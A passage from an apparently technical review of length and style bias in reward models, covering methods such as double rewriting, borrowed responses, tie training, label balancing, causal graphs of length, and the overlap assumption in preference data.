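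The labels in step 3 may also be wrong. When the preference reverses, the method labels B as better, but the reversal could also happen because A′ lost something useful when it was shortened, or because A and B were so close that any rewording would have reversed the order. A classifier checked that the rewrites kept or changed the content as intended and passed about 99% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini is very good at this kind of rewriting or the classifier is lenient.

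### Why rewrites are imperfect, and how to rewrite twice

A language model asked to shorten a response will usually change other things too. It may correct the spelling, smooth the tone or add phrases it often uses. In step 4, the rewritten response is always the rejected one, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to penalise GPT-4o-mini's style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in preference pairs generated by a single pair of models. The trained model became better at telling chosen from rejected responses, but its own responses did not improve to match, which suggests it had learned to recognise the generators.

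Unwanted changes also distort measurements of bias. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for them in *RATE* by rewriting twice. To measure how length affects a reward model's score, they have a language model rewrite a long response as a short one, then rewrite the short one as a long one. They then compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original.

Suppose being long adds 0.5 to the score and correct spelling adds 0.8. The original response is long and has spelling mistakes, which the rewriter always corrects.

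| Version | Length | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | Mistakes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Short | Correct | 2.3 |
| Second rewrite | Long | Correct | 2.8 |

The long original scores 0.3 less than the shorter first rewrite, so a single rewrite would suggest that length lowers this reward model's scores. The second rewrite, which is long again, scores 0.5 more than the first, and that difference is the true effect of length. For responses that start out short, the rewriter lengthens first and then shortens. Averaging over many responses gives the overall effect.

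The correction works if both rewrites contain the same unwanted changes. If the rewriter adds a new fact worth 0.4 whenever it lengthens a response, the estimate becomes 0.9, and a third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help. This is a particular problem for length because it is hard to add 200 words without adding information. Bold text is easier to add or remove without changing the content.

RATE measures a reward model's bias but doesn't retrain it. Still, its two rewrites would probably make a better training pair than an original and one rewrite, because both would have the rewriter's style.

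### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for "robust reward model", avoid rewriting altogether. They note that length, bold text and stock phrases are visible without reading the prompt, whereas quality depends on whether the response answers it. They therefore pair prompts with responses written for other prompts and label the new pairs by rule:

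- If only one of the two responses was written for this prompt, it wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 50% for each response.

Each prompt borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts. Pairing each of the prompt's own two responses with the four borrowed ones gives eight pairs, and pairing the borrowed ones with each other gives six more, which are treated as ties. That makes 14 new pairs for every original one.

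In the original data, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs. In the eight new pairs with a winner, a response that won on its own prompt is as likely to be the off-topic loser as the on-topic winner, so on average the longer response wins half the time. Across the original pair and these eight, the longer response wins about 51% of the time. The new pairs also weaken any other cue that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has thought to measure it.

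Most of the new pairs are easy to judge because one answer is obviously off-topic, such as an answer about tax law to a question about soup. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With these pairs added, the training set grew from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the selected response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model came to favour responses with that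 phrase much more than the robust one did.

When Liu and colleagues left out the ties, the trained language model's responses were as short as with them (1,722 characters against 1,723), and its length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point. This is surprising, because a reward model can get the other new pairs right by checking the topic, and could then go on favouring length between two on-topic responses. The filter may explain the result, since it keeps the pairs where checking the topic was not enough.

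The method is less suited to sycophancy. Borrowed responses can balance a stock phrase such as "You're absolutely right", but whether a response endorses the user's opinion depends on the prompt. An off-topic response can't endorse that opinion, so only the winning responses in the new pairs do.

### Two ways to learn a cue

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically how a cue comes to affect the score. The analysis covers both DPO and ordinary reward models. It uses a *log-linear* model, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and assumes that score differences stay small.

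Take the simplest case, with one feature for quality and one for a cue, each scaled so that its squared difference within a pair averages 1. Let m_q and m_c be the average differences in quality and in the cue, chosen minus rejected, and let ρ be the correlation between the two differences when the order of the responses is random. With unlimited data, training gives the cue a weight of

(2/β) · (m_c − ρ · m_q) / (1 − ρ²).

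The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two ways a reward model can learn a cue. With *mean bias*, chosen responses have more of the cue on average. If m_c = 0.2 and ρ = 0, the fraction is 0.2, and the model rewards the cue. With *correlation leakage*, the cue is correlated with quality. If m_c = 0, m_q = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the fraction is −0.27, and the model penalizes the cue. The weight is negative because chosen responses don't have more of the cue, even though it usually accompanies quality.

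Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that if either mean bias or a correlation is present, the cue "generically" gets a non-zero weight. More data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight, so if the cue stops predicting quality after deployment, the resulting error remains however large the training set was.

"Generically" excludes cases where the two terms cancel exactly, as they do when m_c = ρ · m_q. This exception is important because annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about quality produce it. Their chosen responses have more of the cue only to the extent that the cue accompanies quality. In the example of 1,000 pairs, if annotators picked the better response 84% of the time regardless of length, the fitted length bonus would be zero, even though the longer response is better in 70% of pairs.

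A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to bias a well-fitted reward model. The bias needs a further cause. Annotators may like length for its own sake, the network may capture quality imperfectly and use length as a partial substitute, or training may stop early. Early stopping matters because the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature. With m_q = 0.4 and m_c = 0.2, the cue starts out with half as much weight as quality, even if its final weight would be zero.

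The paper's neural-network experiment is a case of imperfect perception, because the network can infer quality only from noisy features. On test data that reversed the link between the cue and quality, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose *tie training* as a remedy. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in the cue. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random and adds the ties to the ordinary pairs, without changing the loss.

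Random labels on tied pairs train the reward model to score the two responses equally. Suppose the model gives the longer response in a tie a bonus of 1.27. Its loss is 0.25 when the longer response is labeled the winner and 1.52 when it is labeled the loser, for an average of 0.88. With no bonus, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Training therefore shrinks the bonus toward zero, where the average loss is lowest.

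Adding 429 ties to the 1,000 preference pairs, so that ties make up 30% of the data, lowers the length bonus from 1.27 to 0.65 and the quality bonus only from 1.67 to 1.56. With 1,000 ties, the length bonus is 0.40 and the quality bonus is 1.58. Input weights left the length bonus at 1.27.

In the log-linear model, the paper gives a bound on what remains of the cue's weight:

new weight / old weight ≤ α · v₀ / (α · v₀ + (1 − α) · v₁).

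Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the cue difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and their cue differences have five times the usual variance, at most 32% of the weight remains. With 10% ties, the limit is 64%. The proof assumes that adding the ties doesn't indirectly strengthen the pull toward the cue, which isn't guaranteed when there are several cues.

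The ties needn't be exact. In simulations with small differences in quality, the cue's weight still fell sharply.

To test the method on a language model, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance and star rating. Building age, lobby size and number of employees didn't affect quality, but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the same researchers, also reports results for ties in which the irrelevant features differ little.

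| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding ties increased the total amount of training data, but that probably doesn't explain the gains. Both kinds of tie added the same amount, and the high-contrast ones helped more when the correlation was reversed.

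Developers can instead write pairs in which the better response has less of the cue. According to the blog post, each of these "aimed" preferences corrects a bias faster than a tie does. However, the developer has to know which cue to target, and too many aimed pairs will make the model penalize the cue. Ties reduce the weight of any cue that differs between the two responses, including cues nobody has identified.

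*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that combines reweighting with new pairs. It labels every tie against the style that usually wins and gives it a weight of p/(1 − p). If p is the share of ordinary pairs, ties that make up 30% of the data each count 2.3 times. The average style difference over the whole dataset is then zero at the start of training.

### Choosing which ties to use

Rewriting, checking and training on large numbers of ties is expensive, and many ties have no effect on the model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie pushes the model toward equal scores with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. The push is zero when the model already scores them equally, and about 18 times as strong at a difference of 3 as at a difference of 0.1.

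Some ties make the model rely on the cues *more*, because the other weights readjust when a tie enters the data. In a log-linear simulation, the team's formula correctly predicted 99.8% of the time whether a tie would help or hurt. The full calculation requires the curvature of the whole loss around the trained model, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. A less computationally demanding rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score all the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest score differences.

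The team tested the simple rule on the hotel task and on a task with emojis. For the emoji task, they took pairs of a safe and an unsafe response and inserted an emoji a different number of times in each. The safe response usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without emojis.

With 500 ties, the selection rule reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random, and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 59.3%. The rule needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ones.

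The responses in all these ties were constructed to be equal in quality. When annotators or language models have judged the responses equal, choosing the ties with the largest score differences could backfire. A difference may be large because one response really is better, and the rule would then select the worst labeling errors. Moya, Matlia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to construct reliable ties, and that natural preference data will require edits that preserve quality. Neither paper tests whether ties reduce length bias or sycophancy in such data.

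### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

The blog post suggests that companies let annotators rate two responses as about equally good. It adds that some companies seem to collect such ratings already but discard the pairs. The change would be cheap, but it can't remove the annotators' own biases.

Suppose the annotators of the 1,000 pairs compare responses whose quality varies by degrees. If a short response is better than a long one by about three quarters of a step, the two seem equal to them. A reward model that has learned the annotators' preferences also gives both responses the same score, so the difference m is zero and training on the tie doesn't change the model. Such ties can still help if the reward model relies on length more than the annotators do.

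A commenter on the post raised a similar objection. Suppose quick judgements follow how good a response looks at first glance, while careful judgements follow quality more closely but share some of the same errors. Ties chosen by careful judges would correct only the errors those judges don't make. The post's author agreed that tie training can't do better than the best judgement available.

Ties therefore have to come from a better source than the ordinary labels. In mathematics and code, developers can check that two answers are both correct, although one may still explain more than the other. In other domains, they can either use slower, more expert annotators or make edits too small to affect quality much, such as removing bold text.

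## Is length a confounder or part of what people want?

Penalising length, balancing how often longer responses win and writing tied pairs all require deciding how much length should count. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early causal analysis of length bias, treats a strong correlation between length and score as contrary to what people intend, because length alone shouldn't determine whether an answer is helpful. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reply that some questions call for long answers, so a reward model that ignores length gets human preferences wrong. The disagreement is partly about why longer responses win. A causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, can show each possible explanation.

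### Three causal graphs

In a *shared-cause* graph, something such as the strength of the language model makes a response both longer and better, and annotators react only to how good it is:

length ← model strength → quality → label.

Model strength is the confounder here, although papers often use that term for length, which in this case has no effect on the label. A reward model that recognises quality needs no correction, but one that recognises it poorly may use length as a stand-in, and the developer should remove this reliance on length. Input weights can do this if they are based on a good measure of quality, because in the weighted data the longer response is better only half the time.

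In a *useful-detail* graph, length is the route by which detail reaches the reader:

length → detail → usefulness → label.

A worked step makes a response longer and helps the reader. The developer should not remove the advantage that longer responses gain from such useful content, but label balancing would, because it cancels any advantage of length, whatever the source.

In a *taste* graph, annotators like length for itself, perhaps because a long answer looks like more effort:

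length → label.

Most debiasing papers are aimed at removing this effect. Input weights leave it in place, as the 1,000 pairs showed. Label balancing counteracts it, though not necessarily by the right amount.

Real preference data probably mix all three. Lamparth and colleagues write that length contributes to the true reward both directly, by making a response more comprehensive, and through other features such as hedging and sycophancy. They add that preference data alone can't identify the causal graph.

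### Label balancing on the 1,000 pairs

In the running example of 1,000 preference pairs, the longer response is better in 700 and wins in 785. Label balancing gives each of those 785 pairs a weight of 0.5/0.785 = 0.64 and each of the other 215 a weight of 0.5/0.215 = 2.33, so the longer response wins half of the weighted total.

Where the longer response is better, its odds of winning fall from 19 to 5.2. Where it is worse, they fall from 0.67 to 0.18. Both odds shrink by the same factor, 785/215, or about 3.65. In a logistic model, sampling by outcome changes only the intercept. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which might recruit 500 people with a disease and 500 without it, however rare the disease is.

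The length bonus plays the part of the intercept here. If we write every pair as the longer response against the shorter one, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

log odds that the longer response wins = b + q · d,

where d is +1 if the longer response is better and −1 if it is worse. With P for the longer response's overall share of wins, label balancing changes b to

b − log(P / (1 − P)).

The original bonus is 1.27 and the shift is log(0.785/0.215) = 1.30, which leaves a bonus of −0.03. The quality bonus stays at 1.67. Label balancing therefore does almost exactly what the developer wanted on these pairs.

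That success is a coincidence. The next table keeps the annotators the same and changes only how often the longer response is better.

| Longer response is better in | Longer response wins | Shift | Length bonus after label balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 67.5% | 0.73 | +0.54 |
| 70% of pairs | 78.5% | 1.30 | −0.03 |
| 95% of pairs | 92.3% | 2.48 | −1.21 |

The shift exactly cancels the bonus only when the longer response is better in 69% of pairs. When that share is 95%, the reward model learns to penalise length, giving the better response a 95% chance of winning if it is shorter but only 61% if it is longer. The 50% row also applies when a developer uses input weights and then label balancing, so using both is worse here than label balancing alone.

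A developer can't work out the right correction from the overall win rate, because it combines the annotators' taste for length with how often the longer response is better. Suppose the annotators have no taste for length and choose the better response 84% of the time. If the longer response is better in 92% of pairs, it wins 78.5% of them, as in the original example. The right correction is now zero, but label balancing still subtracts 1.30. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to know which response is better in at least a sample of pairs, from a source other than these labels.

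Entropy balancing on the label has the same weakness. Its weights are proportional to exp(−λ · gap), where the gap is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. If the responses differ by g words, the weights multiply the longer one's odds of winning by exp(−2λg). In a well-fitted logistic model, this amounts to subtracting 2λ points from a response's score for every word. With the λ of 0.00128 from the earlier example, the penalty is about 0.26 points per 100 words. Developers who balance the average gap this way therefore apply a fixed penalty per word, whose size comes from the data without regard to quality.

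The same methods fare differently under the three graphs. The following table assumes that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs and that the reward model can recognise the better response. In the last row, "better" means only "more accurate", and annotators cast their extra votes for longer responses because the added detail helped them.

| Graph | Right length bonus | Raw pairs | Input weights | Label balancing |
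|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Taste | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 | −0.03 |
| Useful detail | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | −0.03 |

The last two rows describe identical data. No weights computed from those pairs and labels can be right in both.

### Length balancing on real preferences

Bu and colleagues tested length balancing on WebGPT, with a reward model built on the language model Vicuna-7B. They grouped response pairs by length gap, in bins of 10 tokens, and balanced each bin so that the longer response won about as often as it lost. They also tested ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for length and quality.

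| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors where annotators chose the longer response | Errors where they chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both standard corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer response. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". They suggest that readers who ask for an explanation "like I'm five" want a longer answer than readers who ask what makes garlic spicy. But they sorted the test pairs by whether the longer response won, not by what the prompt asked for. A reward model that stops favouring length will nearly always do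 worse on the length-sensitive pairs and better on the length-neutral ones, even if the annotators' preference for length was purely a matter of taste. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that length carried information, though that information could be about taste.

Their adaptive method, ALBM, lets the importance of length depend on the prompt:

score = quality(x, y) + a(x) · length reward(x, y).

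Three small output layers on a shared network compute the three parts, and training separates the length reward from the quality reward much as in ODIN. The factor a(x) depends only on the prompt, so training can make it large for requests that need an explanation and small for simple questions.

The method did better than length balancing and ODIN on every dataset and base model the team tried, but its results against the ordinary reward model were mixed. The adaptive version scored one point higher than the ordinary model on WebGPT and 1.7 points higher on a subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, but 1.7 points lower on the Stack data. With two other base models, it scored lower than the ordinary model on WebGPT, by 1.2 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.3 points with Vicuna-13B.

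The language models differed more clearly after reinforcement learning with PPO. Training with the ordinary reward model increased the average response length from 198 tokens to 261. GPT-4o then compared these longer responses with those from each corrected model.

| Reward model used in PPO | Mean length (tokens) | Wins against the ordinary version | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
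| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive method | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Length balancing made responses much shorter than they were before training, which looks like the over-correction in the 95% row above. A judge that favours long answers might also have exaggerated length balancing's losses. The same bias can't explain the adaptive method's advantage, because its responses were shorter than the ordinary version's and still won more often than they lost.

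The adaptive method doesn't settle which causal graph is right, because it learns a(x) from the annotators' choices. If annotators are impressed by long answers to legal questions, a(x) will be large for those questions, whether or not the extra text helps anyone.

### Do readers want the extra words?

People's preference for length varies with the question. *Search Arena* (2025) reports votes between chatbots that search the web and fits a length coefficient alongside the models' strengths. The coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts and 0.156 for factual lookups. We would expect this difference if people chose longer answers because they needed the detail, but not if they liked long answers regardless of the question. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) points to similar findings outside chatbots that people prefer simple explanations of simple events and accept complicated ones only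 when the subject requires them.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, directly separated length from information. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen short human captions of photographs in two ways. One version added details from other people's captions of the same image, and the other said the same thing in more words, for example by describing three girls as "engaged in the activity of playing" a video game instead of playing one. The two versions were matched for length, and 30 participants clearly preferred the detailed one. The useful-detail graph predicts this pattern, although a one-sentence caption is very different from a chatbot's answer.

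Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, similarly conclude that length influences GPT-4's judgments mainly by adding information. The win rate rose when they asked for more detailed responses, but fell below 50% when they pasted the same response three times. But a response repeated three times is obviously defective, so the test can't rule out that GPT-4 favors padding that is better disguised.

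*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests padding more fairly, using 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three language-model judges favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44. The same judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut to 40% of its length. They seem to favour both content and length itself, so the useful-detail and taste graphs would both apply to the same judge.

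Human votes also show signs of a taste for length. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but says an unmeasured difference could also explain the preference. Length might impress users in the same way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

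People's comments about long answers don't settle whether length is part of what they want. In an 11-person study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to report scanning a chatbot's longer answers than reading them through, yet when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer answers. They may have found what they needed by scanning, or they may have liked the appearance of thoroughness.

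Even if annotators want length only where it helps, a reward model may not learn the distinction. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, replaced the prompts in a test set with an empty prompt or with randomly chosen prompts. Six reward models still favoured the same response in more than 85% of pairs. A model that barely uses the prompt can't be scoring length by how much detail the prompt calls for. This supports correcting the reward model whichever graph describes the annotators, but not removing the effect of length entirely. Cai and colleagues argue that forcing quality and length to be unrelated "is not always reasonable", for instance when the user has asked for a particular length.

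### The case for judging at equal length

Some researchers accept that people like longer answers but still want to take length out of the comparison. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a judge would prefer if both models' responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. The exposure here is which model wrote the response, so length is a mediator between model and verdict. They call this mediator "undesirable" and estimate the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through it.

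The strongest argument in "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" is that controlling for length makes win rates harder to manipulate. GPT-4's ordinary win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose, but its length-controlled win rate only ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. A preference that is harmless in an annotator can become harmful once developers optimise for it, because adding words is much easier than adding substance. The length-controlled ranking also agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 (p = 0.07). Because those votes were not corrected for length, the improvement suggests that GPT-4 as a judge favoured longer answers more than the human voters did. It is weak evidence about whether the voters' own preference was legitimate.

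Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang apply the same idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add length, headers, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots. Length mattered far more than formatting. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Users can consult the controlled ranking to compare the models' substance, or the original if they care about the whole experience.

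However, this regression can have the same problem as label balancing. It has a term for each model's average strength but none for the quality of the individual response. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality, and setting it to zero removes that effect too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a reasoning question on which a written-out chain of thought makes an answer both longer and better. They also concede that what counts as a confounder depends partly on interpretation.

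Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and kept intact the ones that compared well with the baseline at a similar length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate rose to 25.9% without a penalty on the length coefficient, because the regression attributed the poor results to shortness. Adding a penalty to keep the coefficient small reduced the rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a related concern that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model ever writes responses of comparable length to the baseline's.

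Equal-length comparison suits a leaderboard better than a reward model, which has to rank short and long answers to the same prompt and so can't leave open how long answers should be. Fein and colleagues set a more modest target for reward models. Extra words should make no difference to the score when correctness is held fixed, but scores may still be related to length overall. This works well for school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. For advice or explanation, one would also have to hold usefulness fixed, and people disagree about how much detail is useful.

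Users could settle part of the question by stating the length they want. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is ill-defined for many prompts and puts a limit in the instruction instead. In its experiments, changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so even the controlled measure depends on length. Cai and colleagues train reward models on prompts with length requirements, so that the model can learn to separate a request for length from a preference about content. Neither approach determines how long an answer should be when the user hasn't specified a length.

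### Experiments that could decide

Li and colleagues call for randomised trials of length and formatting. A useful trial would vary padding and detail separately on ordinary chatbot prompts and have people choose between the versions. If length and preference are linked only by a shared cause, neither change should affect people's choices. If people want useful detail, added steps should win and padding shouldn't, especially on prompts that need explaining. If they have a taste for length itself, padding should win too. About 800 judgements would be enough to detect a 55% preference for padded answers with 80% power, which would cost little compared with collecting a preference dataset. In the counterfactual pairs described at the start, people slightly disfavoured several surface cues on average. This is evidence against a strong taste for padding, but there were only 100 pairs per cue.

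Choices alone can't show whether detail was useful, so the trial also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on readers' impressions. Readers could answer questions about the material afterwards, or try to carry out the instructions they were given. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality, and their pairwise judgements matched the intended order only 67% of the time. Existing verbosity ratings don't help much either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tells annotators to judge length against what the prompt calls for, but they give the same rating whether the extra length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

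Lamparth and colleagues propose applying the correction at several partial strengths to find out whether it is merely too large or removes something informative. At each strength, the developer would train a language model against the corrected scores and measure the true quality of its responses. If the correction is only too large, a weaker version should improve on no correction. If every strength lowers quality, the reward model's preference for length probably helped it identify better responses.

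## Is there enough overlap for the weights to work?

Even after a developer has decided how much length should count, the weights can fail if the data contain too few pairs in which the shorter response is better. In the 1,000 preference pairs, inverse weighting separated length from quality by giving more weight to the 300 pairs of this kind. If there were only ten, they would have to count as 500, and if there were none, no weights would help.

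This is the *overlap* assumption, also called positivity. For the propensity score e(d), where d stands for the measured differences between the two responses, it requires that

0 < e(d) < 1 for every d that can occur.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain that this condition is enough to define an effect but not to estimate it reliably. Many modern estimators need *strict overlap*, which adds a fixed margin η:

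η ≤ e(d) ≤ 1 − η.

With η = 0.05, each response in every pair must have had at least a 5% chance of being the longer one.

### What poor overlap costs

The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If the longer response is better in a share p of n pairs, the stabilised weights are 0.5/p where it is better and 0.5/(1 − p) where it is worse. The weights add up to n and their squares to n/(4p(1 − p)), so the effective sample size is 4p(1 − p) · n. For 1,000 pairs:

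| Longer response is better in | Weight of a pair where it is worse | Effective sample size | Change in the weighted win rate if one such label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of pairs | 1.67 | 840 | 0.17 points |
| 95% of pairs | 10 | 190 | 1 point |
| 99% of pairs | 50 | 40 | 5 points |

In the last row, ten pairs have half the total weight, so an annotator could change the result by misreading one of them. The formula is only a rough guide to how well a neural network will train on the weighted pairs, because it describes weighted averages such as win rates.

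### Structural gaps and chance gaps

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes structural gaps in overlap, where a combination of exposure and covariates can't occur, from chance gaps, where the combination can occur but is missing from the sample.

Refusals by their nature provide almost no overlap, because a response such as "I can't help with that" is almost never longer than a full answer to the same prompt.

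Doctors give penicillin to patients with a known allergy only by mistake, and Zivich and colleagues call this gap in overlap structural even though the probability isn't exactly zero. Long refusals are similar. The few that exist are probably lectures or offers of alternatives, and a weight of 50 would make them stand in for short refusals they don't resemble. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in even thinking about the missing potential outcomes in such cases.

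It's impossible to tell from the data alone which kind of gap they contain. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics received the treatment. Such people may always receive it, or 1% of them may not, in which case a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated people 86% of the time. AI developers can investigate this more easily than epidemiologists, because they can often sample thousands more responses from the same language models and see whether the missing combination turns up.

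More data can fill a gap that arose by chance. A statistical model can also bridge one by extrapolating from similar cases, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions. Zivich and colleagues note that in their example, a logistic regression without an interaction term gives usable propensities. A random forest gives similar ones at one setting, but at another it estimates that the 15 people had no chance of going untreated, so calculating the weights would mean dividing by zero. A moderate propensity score may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the data.

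More data of the same kind can't fill a structural gap. The developer has to narrow the question to exclude the affected pairs, rely on a model to extrapolate, or write new pairs that contain the missing combination.

### From raw text to latent features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when labels on existing pairs can predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. Their exposure is the whole text of a pair, meaning the prompt x and the responses y and y′. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is the label that a person would give to that text. Besides consistency and no unmeasured confounding, they need overlap:

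0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for every prompt and every two responses.

No dataset comes close to covering these combinations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible responses of just 50 tokens, and most pairs in a preference dataset occur only once. The assumption could hold in theory, because a language model may give nearly every text some tiny probability, but that wouldn't help estimate a preference from real data.

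*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes a different problem with raw text, which arises when the exposure is a single property of that text. Suppose we want to know whether polite emails get faster replies. The text of an email should contain every confounder, such as the topic, but it also determines whether the email is polite. If we adjust for the whole text, the propensity is therefore always 0 or 1. The same happens with length in preference data, because the text of the two responses determines their word counts.

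Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's solution is to replace the text with *latent features*, a shorter list of the properties that matter. One function turns the prompt into features z_x, such as its topic or the type of task. Another turns a prompt and response into features z, such as correctness, style and length. They then make two assumptions:

- *Latent sufficiency*: the text affects the reward only through these features, so R(x, y) = R(z_x, z).
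- *Latent positivity*: every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses can occur, so 0 < P(Z_x = z_x, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1.

Together with consistency and no unmeasured confounding, these give their main proposition:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z_x = z_x, Z = z, Z′ = z′].

In the proof, sufficiency lets us replace the texts with their features, because texts with the same features get the same reward. Latent positivity ensures that pairs with those features exist, and the absence of confounding lets us look only at those pairs without changing the expected label. Consistency means that the labels recorded for those pairs are the potential outcomes we wanted. The average label on old pairs with the same features therefore predicts the preference on a new pair.

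Latent positivity is a much weaker requirement than overlap in raw text, but it is still hard to meet. With five yes-or-no features for the prompt and ten for each of the two responses, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. Some will be rare because their features conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a complete answer usually needs elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct.

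The features are also unknown, so the network has to learn them from the data. If it misses something people care about, sufficiency fails. If it learns a cue that merely accompanies quality, the reward model may rely on that cue. The proposition therefore states what a good set of features would achieve, but not how to find one.

### Two experiments with limited overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features usually vary together. Responses in UltraFeedback have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label each pair. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the within-pair differences in the two scores. They trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on the labels and fixed embeddings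 (numerical summaries of the text) from Llama-3-8B, without giving it the two scores.

They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which the two features favoured different responses. The second column of the table shows how common such conflicts are, according to their formula for bell-shaped differences.

| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
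|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

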